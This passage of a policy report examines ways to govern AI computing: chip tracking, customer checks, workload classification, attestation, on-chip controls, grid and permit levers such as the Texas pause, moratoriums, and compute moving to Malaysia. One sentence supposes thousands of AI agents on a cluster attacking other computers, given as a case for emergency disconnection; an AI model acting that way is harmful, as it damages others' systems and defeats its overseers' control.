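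Nvidia's decision makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable, at least when the operator cooperates. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and a single cluster needed about that many H100s to reach the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for ignoring it. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, which should help catch buyers who install the software on some chips and sell the rest.

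Under the Chip Security Act, officials could learn that someone had diverted a chip but could not switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

### Identifying the customers

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still serve a customer the government wants to exclude. A know-your-customer check for computing would cover the customer's owners, its senior staff and how it intends to use the chips.

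The first company named on a contract may reveal little about who ultimately uses the chips, as the Speedmatrix case shows. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). US and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously and welcomed government scrutiny.

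If the report about the Johor site is correct, neither an inspection nor a signal test would have revealed Alibaba's role, because the chips never had to leave Malaysia. YTL could have checked its tenant and found a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent, Megaspeed. Tracing Megaspeed's owners would not have been enough either, since Alibaba reportedly used the chips and did not need to own any part of the company to do so.

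In a colocation arrangement like this, the data-center operator provides space, power and cooling while the tenant controls the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that such operators may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Most also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia does not require data centers to name their end users, and in November its trade ministry had no details of operators' customers in China. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

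A rule therefore has to apply to whoever controls access to the chips, which in this case was Speedmatrix. If that company sells capacity to a reseller, the reseller must also identify its own customers and give officials the records. The US export rule's test of where a parent company is based can catch declared subsidiaries. Officials can find front companies by checking who pays the bills and whose staff administer the accounts. A company with five employees that rents 2,000 chips should have to explain what it does with them.

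Blacklists are easier to apply because an operator can check a name against a list in seconds. In late November the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-center operators to be told not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But a new company will not be on the list, even if the people who run it also ran a blacklisted one.

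Nvidia's own rules require its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The limit does little to control large users. If it were measured in chips, a partner with 10,000 H100s could devote 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the export rule's threshold.

Even a provider that checks its customers honestly can miss one who rents from several providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, so a provider might issue a warning at 3.5 million. A customer who split the run equally among five providers would use only 1.4 million at each and trigger no warning.

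Officials could add up a customer's computing use across providers only if every provider reported it under the same customer identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates customer checks as near-term mainly for this reason, even though a single provider could introduce them easily.

### Checking the workload

A cloud provider already knows a good deal about what its customers do without reading their data. For billing and maintenance, it records which chips they use and for how long, how the chips connect, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. According to the paper, this monitoring could be deployed now, although it does not cover companies that own their chips.

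Billing records can rule out many customers. An H100 running at full speed with 16-bit numbers performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer who has used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours cannot have completed a 16-bit training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum is half that, 1.4 million hours. Officials could leave alone customers who have used fewer than 1.4 million hours, unless those customers also rented elsewhere.

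For the remaining customers, the pattern of use can help distinguish training a model from serving one. During training, the chips constantly exchange corrections, which produces regular network traffic, and they draw a lot of power for weeks. When a company serves a model to the public, activity rises and falls with demand. Programs that learned these differences from records such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

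That figure is for distinguishing AI training from other computing under cooperative conditions. The paper says classifiers can also tell training from inference, but it gives no accuracy figure. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction harder because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it would when serving users. Nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when customers try to disguise training. Accuracy falls when customers spread a run over several providers.

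Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each kind. It will flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs. Only 28 percent of the flagged jobs will be training runs, so a flag is a reason to ask the customer for an explanation but poor grounds for cutting off access.

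Companies that host models can see more. In his September 2026 paper on inference, Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon record how many tokens each request uses and can connect requests to an account. He rates this as deployable. But someone who rents bare chips and installs an open-weight model runs their own serving software, so the cloud provider can see the chips' activity but not the requests. Requiring customers to hand over those requests would give officials more information but intrude much more on privacy.

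### What a chip can prove about its work

Attestation could let a customer prove facts about a workload without revealing its data. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software carries Nvidia's signature, and it can then sign a report on its state. An outsider can check the signature on the report to confirm that it came from a real H100 running approved software.

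A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what happens inside. Combined with attestation, it could allow a developer to prove that a safety test produced a given result, or that a training run stayed below a limit, without giving the regulator the weights. A host could also prove that it was running an unaltered copy of an open-weight model. Someone who had removed the model's refusals would not volunteer for this check, so a government would have to make it a condition of access to a large cluster.

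*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload attestation on AI chips as requiring research and development. Citing earlier work, it reports that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support workloads running across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would add this. Frontier training needs thousands of chips. Protected environments on ordinary processors also have a poor security record, and researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, SGX.

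Ansari is more optimistic about attestation for inference, which he rates as near-term, or roughly two to three years away. The technology is already commercially available, but the four companies do not offer it in their model services. A protected environment limited to one chip would still be too small for a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

Another proposal would have developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat the training for one interval and check whether it produces the next saved copy. Only a small share of the training would need repeating, and one percent of GLM-5's would take 758 H100s less than three days. However, the check would have to run on a cluster that both the developer and the regulator trusted, and researchers have not yet developed a secure and efficient version.

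### Limits built into the chip

The most ambitious proposals would make the chip count operations or stop working without permission. In one design, thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold an allowance that runs down with use. If no new signed license arrives before the allowance reaches zero, the circuits block essential functions. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

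A second design puts a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it monitors everything going in and out. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest approach would use counters already in the H100. Engineers built these to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's internal software, so they suit only companies that intend to comply.

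The ratings in the table below come from the April paper unless marked otherwise. "Deployable" means that working technology exists, whether or not any government requires it.

| Method | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Deployable | No total across providers |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Labor |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion | No systematic tests against evasion |
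| Customer checks | Near-term | Coordination between providers |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | Chips that stay offline |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Reports from later owners |
| Attestation of inference | Near-term (September paper) | Not part of major model services |
| Attestation of training | Research needed | Large numbers of chips |
| Replay of training segments | Research needed | A secure, efficient method |
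| On-chip counting and off-switches | Research needed | No working prototype of governance grade |
| Limits on chip-to-chip connections | Speculative | No such chips exist |
| Joint approval of training by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

These ratings are informed judgments. For the September paper, a second person independently rated seven of the twenty methods, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. Signal-delay location has advanced since April, because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May.

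On-chip controls can be useful even if they can be broken. A company trying to avoid paperwork will probably give up if breaking them costs more than complying. A state could open and alter individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. The greater danger is that a state could insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

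The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If training methods improve threefold each year, the slowest rate given earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ by mid-2032. The 758 H100s, which would have none of the new controls, could train it in about nine days.

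## Using electricity supply as a lever

Controls built into AI chips would take years to become common, but governments already regulate electricity. A large cluster cannot run without power, and its owner usually needs permission to draw that power from the public grid.

Officials can make data centers report how much power they use, order them to use less, decide whether new ones may connect to the grid, or stop new ones from being built.

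| Use | Who decides | Usual legal purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of electricity use | National or state government | Energy efficiency and planning |
| Approval of a grid connection (interconnection) | Utility and grid operator, under a regulator's rules | Reliability and a fair division of costs |
| Ordered reduction (curtailment) or disconnection | Grid operator and utility | Preventing blackouts |
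| Moratorium on new data centers | Legislature, or a governor using existing powers | Electricity bills, water and local objections |

Lawmakers wrote almost all of these rules to protect the grid and the people who pay for it. Officials would probably need a new law to refuse a connection because of the model a developer planned to train.

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale electricity sales, while the states regulate retail sales and most construction. Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs under state supervision and largely outside FERC's authority.

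In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, for connecting large users. PJM wanted to curtail power to those that had no matching new generation, but FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A federal order to curtail a cluster because of its models would be harder to defend under the same law, since PJM at least had a grid-related reason.

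### From chips to megawatts

Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, ran about 200,000 AI chips on about 300 megawatts:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kilowatts per chip

This fits the earlier figure of about 1.25 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server, before cooling. A cluster of 750 chips, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, therefore draws:

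750 × 1.5 ≈ 1,100 kilowatts, or 1.1 megawatts

The table converts the main legal thresholds for electricity into numbers of H100 chips. It also shows how long a cluster of that size would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | H100 chips | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Would it notice 750 chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-center reporting | 0.5 megawatts | about 400 | 2 years | Yes |
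| US Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | 20 megawatts | about 13,300 | 22 days | No |
| FERC orders, June 2026 | 50 megawatts | about 33,300 | 9 days | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 megawatts | 50,000 | 6 days | No |

Only the EU rule would apply to the cluster. It requires an annual report from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, not counting cooling. The reports mainly cover energy, water and waste heat, and do not identify customers or models. If the 750 chips were part of a larger data center, the report would include them in the site's total.

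A cluster of newer chips could fall outside even this rule. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so 223 B300s, enough to exceed the export rule's threshold, would draw about 390 kilowatts, roughly 40 percent as much as 758 H100s. A limit in megawatts, like a limit on the number of chips, therefore allows more computing with each generation of chips.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for new customers that need 50 megawatts or more at a single site, as National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains. The operators may propose other definitions of a large load. Writers often give the US federal threshold as 20 megawatts, but that figure comes from a proposal that the Energy Department sent to FERC in October 2025, according to POWER magazine's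 *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026).

Thresholds this high make sense for managing a grid. Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) equates 20 megawatts with the needs of 15,000 to 20,000 homes, so 750 chips use about as much electricity as 800 to 1,100 homes. A utility can usually supply that without a special study. But a developer could build a 49,000-H100 cluster in Texas that stays under 75 megawatts and finish a training run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about six days.

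### The Texas pause

By the summer of 2026, companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 1,800 projects needing 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that demand on the Texas grid reached a record 91 gigawatts on July 22. Many of the connection requests were probably speculative, since a developer can apply at several sites and build at one.

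On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the projects. The order covered data centers of every size and type, including those for cryptocurrency and cloud storage (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power each large project could have. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers until the audit was complete (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

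The audit gives the best evidence so far of what a government can learn by controlling connections. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the Public Utility Commission had earlier asked 377 data-center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. Under Abbott's order, any project that failed to supply the information would be denied a connection. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by December 3, 95 percent of the projects in the audit had responded to a survey of more than 250 questions.

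Developers were much less willing to let the public see their answers. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their data, and only six had indicated they would agree. ERCOT then offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact coordinates. A regulator can still use confidential answers, but journalists and researchers cannot check them.

Abbott wanted to know about each project's financing, power, water, ownership and effects on its neighbors, according to TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). His list did not include chips, customers or models. Ownership information could help with know-your-customer checks, though the Speedmatrix case in Malaysia suggests that a site's owner may not know who uses the chips. Texas could also ask for the number and type of chips, and could justify the question as a grid concern because AI training can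 make a site's power use rise and fall suddenly.

In November, the environmental agency said it had learned that the audit was complete and had resumed its paused permit reviews. It had already issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But on December 3, ERCOT said it still planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it on December 17. The agency may have meant that ERCOT had finished collecting data. Either way, permitting resumed before the Public Utility Commission had received the findings.

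Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised to block all data-center approvals until the legislature passes rules on electricity, water, tax breaks and residents' involvement (Infobae, *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos*, 2026). After the election, she said she did not think she could stop projects already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

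A moratorium would leave much computing untouched. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts of projects under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 25 gigawatts could run almost 17 million AI chips. Projects totaling about 90 gigawatts more are at an earlier stage, where a moratorium could stop them.

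### Connections with conditions

Ireland has limited data centers' grid connections for longer. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021, the energy regulator told grid companies to consider each center's location, ability to generate power and willingness to reduce demand before offering a connection. In practice, this stopped most new connections around Dublin.

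In December 2025, the regulator replaced this near-freeze with conditions. A large new data center must have on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches the capacity it requests. After a six-year transition, it must also get 80 percent of its annual electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland.

These conditions protect other customers, but they could make it harder to use electricity to control AI later. A data center that can meet its full demand from its own generators can keep running after it is disconnected from the grid. A government that wanted to keep the option of cutting its power would also need legal authority over the generators.

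US grid operators moved in a similar direction in their November 2026 responses to FERC's June orders. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, and others proposed rules under which users bring their own generating capacity or reduce demand when asked (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A grid operator could attach a report on installed chips to such a review, but FERC would have to accept that the information serves a purpose related to electricity.

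### Ordering a cluster to use less power

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to accept disconnection during grid emergencies. Elsewhere, data centers can agree to limits by contract. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes three new services that FERC told PJM in December 2025 to offer users located next to a power plant. The first provides grid power temporarily, when it is available, until the necessary upgrades are complete. The second guarantees power up to a fixed number of megawatts and forbids taking more. The third is a contract for power without that guarantee.

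For example, a 100-megawatt data center next to an 80-megawatt gas plant could buy a guaranteed 20 megawatts from the grid. If the gas plant failed, the data center would have to turn off most of its chips or start its backup generators.

Brief power cuts of this kind do little to slow AI development. If a grid operator curtailed a cluster for 100 hours a year, the cluster would lose about 1.1 percent of its computing time. Training could resume from the last saved copy of the model when the power returned. A government could stop a training run only for as long as it kept the power off.

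Disconnection could be more useful in an emergency. If thousands of agents on one cluster were attacking other computers, cutting the power would stop them quickly, provided the order also covered backup generators. But it would also shut down every other customer's servers in the building, which might include a hospital's records system. A grid company can usually disconnect only the whole site, while a cooperative operator can turn off particular servers, so cutting the power makes more sense as a last resort against an operator who refuses.

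### What a power reading cannot show

Suppose a meter records a steady 10 megawatts. The site could hold about 6,700 H100s or about 4,800 B300s, and the B300s would together have almost two and a half times the processing capacity of the H100s, measured in TPP. It could also hold nearly 3,000 cryptocurrency-mining machines or many thousands of ordinary servers. Even if officials knew that the chips were H100s, the reading would not identify the AI model or the customer.

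Training leaves a pattern in power use because chips working on the same model compute together and then pause together while they exchange results. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it found that power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. An ordinary billing meter would miss these changes because it records an average over 15 minutes or an hour, but a grid operator could install a faster recorder at a large site. However, the changes can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so data centers have good reason to smooth them out with batteries or filler calculations, which would also hide the pattern.

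The software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy used records from inside the cluster. A meter at the edge of the site measures the combined power use of every tenant's servers and the cooling system, so officials should not expect the same accuracy from it. In a 100-megawatt data center, 750 chips account for about 1 percent of the power, and a warm afternoon could raise the cooling load by more than that.

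Power readings are better at ruling things out. A site with a 1-megawatt connection and no generators cannot run more than about 670 H100s, whatever its owner says. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so it also requires a minimum amount of energy:

7 million hours × 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 10.5 million kilowatt-hours

This is about what 1,000 American households use in a year. A site that used a tenth as much during the months in question could not have completed such a run on H100s. Newer chips need less electricity for the same run, so officials would have to assume the site had the most efficient chips available.

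Even this test depends on knowing all of a cluster's power sources. An owner could split the cluster among several ordinary connections, as some cryptocurrency miners in China did after the country banned mining in 2021, or generate power on site.

### Data centers with their own power

The Texas pause did not stop projects that supplied their own electricity, because they did not need a grid connection. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining workaround. President Trump had invited large technology companies to the White House in March 2026 to commit to developing their own power generation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Private generation may keep household bills down, but it moves data centers out of the grid regulator's control.

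Projects that use gas turbines still face some regulation, because a turbine usually needs an air-pollution permit. So when Abbott extended the Texas pause to environmental permits in September, the pause covered some projects that his August order had missed. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* describes the extension as a temporary ban on air permits.

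Enforcement can lag behind construction. xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus before it had a permit for them. In July 2025, the county health department approved 15 turbines, which could generate about 247 megawatts, or 16.5 megawatts each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, one turbine could power 11,000 chips, almost 15 times as many as in the 750-chip cluster.

Data centers next to a power plant often stay connected to the grid. In December 2025, FERC decided that all such users in PJM's area benefit from the services that balance the grid and restart it after a blackout, and must pay for them. The grid operator therefore still knows about these sites. A site with no grid connection leaves other records, such as a gas pipeline contract, an air permit and an order for generating equipment.

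Shortages of power equipment already limit how fast companies can build large computing clusters. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 new customers were waiting several years for delivery. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the power entering a site, often took two years or more to arrive.

Restricting sales of turbines and transformers to data centers would be a much cruder control than restricting AI chips, because power stations and factories need the same equipment and a data center can use smaller engines, fuel cells or batteries instead. A 750-chip cluster needs only one large diesel generator of the kind hospitals keep for emergencies. Turbine orders could still help officials find sites with tens of thousands of chips. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that chip supply was a greater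 concern for newly permitted projects in Texas than Hinojosa's moratorium would be, provided the moratorium covered only projects without permits.

### Moratoriums

New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-center permits in June 2026 (Dalban (2026), *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium by executive order on new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest type. The legislature's stricter bill had still not reached her in early December, when lawmakers and residents rallied for it (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium in April on projects of 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul's was the first statewide moratorium in the country to take effect.

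Other states are moving in the same direction. Legislators in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills by March 2026, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that 11 percent of the data center bills he counted in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in his earlier count. In Colorado, two competing bills failed in 2026, and legislators are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale sites for the 2027 session, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026).

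Most state proposals address electricity bills, water and local control, but one federal bill aims to govern AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The laws would have to include a federal approval system for AI products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites calls by AI researchers for a pause in development and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

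The bill gained support after the November elections. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that received the bill, has also backed a national moratorium. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

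The bill is still unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because his administration wants more data centers. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Some Democrats also oppose the bill, including Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who said he would not help hand China the lead in AI.

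A common objection is that a power limit affects all computing, including work unrelated to advanced AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says data centers also support banking, air travel and remote medical care. City Journal's *New York Has a Data-Center Panic, Not a Policy* (2026) argues that New York's bill would permanently raise the cost of even fairly small sites, including "edge" data centers, which process data close to users to reduce delays.

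The federal bill's definition of an AI data center partly addresses this objection (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). A site qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also qualifies if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware directly with liquid. Two servers with eight H100s each together draw about 20 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary servers usually draws much less, so power per rack is a better sign of AI chips than the building's total power.

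The test would still wrongly include some clusters and miss others. A new supercomputer for weather forecasting could easily exceed 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling. A developer could avoid the rack limit by installing one air-cooled H100 server per rack, and a cluster of 750 chips would draw far less than 20 megawatts. Officials could still cover that cluster under the first part of the definition if they decided that its use of AI was "at scale", but then they would be judging what the chips do, which they cannot determine from a power reading.

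A moratorium could also slow other computing before it slowed the most advanced AI. If no one can build new data centers, the price of computing in existing ones will rise, and a leading AI company can probably pay more than a university or a small business. Existing clusters would keep running, and some are already large enough to train frontier models. Data center developers could also build in another country, as many did in the Malaysian state of Johor after neighboring Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019.

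## When computing moves to another country

After Singapore's moratorium, companies had to go only as far as Johor, Malaysia, across a causeway about a kilometer long. A limit on electricity, buildings or chips in one country can also lead companies to move their computing to another, so a government needs to know how much moving would cost a company and which of the government's rules would still apply afterward.

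### Three ways to move

A company can build a data center abroad or rent chips in someone else's. It can also send its data to a foreign contractor, who trains the model and returns the weights.

Building a cluster abroad takes the most capital. If an H100 costs $30,000, 758 of them cost almost $23 million, not including networks and a building. A site that needs a new grid connection may take years, and the host government can inspect, tax or disconnect it. A company that rents computing pays by the hour, uses the provider's power connection and can leave when the contract ends.

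Files cross borders easily. At four bytes of text per token, GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens come to about 114 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in a little over a day:

(114 × 10¹²) × 8 ÷ (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 91,000 seconds

The finished weights would take about ten minutes to send back. A company can also carry its data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, roughly three times as many as the November 2026 export rule allows without a license. Open-weight models make such projects easier because a contractor abroad can download the base model, and the client only has to send its own data.

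Distance causes little trouble when computing moves abroad. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Johor, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip. This delay doesn't affect a training run inside one building, and a person using a chatbot would hardly notice it. It would slow a training run split between the two places, though, because the chips in each place would have to wait for updates from the other.

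Cheap electricity is also a weaker reason to move than it seems. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours. If electricity costs 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour abroad, the owner saves about $660 a year on a $30,000 chip. Getting a grid connection two years sooner is probably worth more, since chips lose value as faster ones come out.

Legal access to chips can matter more than all of these costs. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) treats the ability to obtain and use advanced chips as a critical factor for data-center projects outside the United States. A Chinese developer that cannot legally buy the chips it wants at home has a reason to rent them abroad even at a higher price.

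### Singapore's moratorium and Johor's growth

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to January 2022, and the government has rationed new capacity since then. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 the figure was more than 1,300 megawatts, although this included sites that developers were still building or planning.

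Singapore's earlier growth gives a rough idea of how much of this was displacement. Its trade ministry said the government had approved 14 data centers on state industrial land over about five years, with a total capacity of 768 megawatts. Three more years at that rate would have added about 460 megawatts, or 35 percent of Johor's total in 2024. But developers rarely build everything they plan. If they finish only half of the Johor projects, that share would rise to about 70 percent.

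Chinese demand is the other main explanation. By the industry estimate given earlier, about 700 megawatts of Malaysia's capacity served the Chinese market, more than Singapore would have added during the pause. The two explanations overlap because some Chinese customers would have rented in Singapore if there had been room. Johor also had cheaper land and would have attracted some projects even without Singapore's moratorium.

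Singapore was trying to limit the strain on its own grid and land, and the pause did that regardless of where the computing went. A moratorium meant to slow AI development would have achieved much less, because a customer in Beijing can use chips in Johor as easily as chips in Singapore.

### How Chinese companies came to rent in Southeast Asia

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) noted that the United States had acted alone and that the long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed.

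Renting chips soon became a way around the controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek used cloud providers and other third parties to access Nvidia's A100 chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. From November 17, a seller needed a license to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. BIS did not explain whether a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer had bought them "for" that customer.

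Many companies assumed that it had not. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent legally.

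In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit how much computing power other countries could accumulate. Its AI Diffusion Rule allowed unlimited exports to 18 allies. By default, officials would refuse licenses for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much.

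Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exceptions to the allocations. Any buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large approved operators from the United States and allied countries could build data centers in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other country. An operator with a million chips could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

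The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead issued a narrower warning to companies that supply chips to data centers. If a data center is used to train models for Chinese customers, BIS said, its suppliers should treat that as a sign that the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The legal status of ordinary commercial rental of computing power remained unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access the "path of least resistance" around limits on physical chips.

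In January 2026, the administration opened a legal route for some sales to China itself, with BIS considering licenses case by case for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American users, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to install H200s in Shanghai while BIS was becoming stricter about the same chips in Johor.

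The tightening began on May 31, 2026, when BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operated (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). But according to Holland & Knight (2026), the same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had until further notice, and did not define the term.

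A large amount of computing power could pass through one intermediary, such as Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, almost 400 times the threshold in the November rule.

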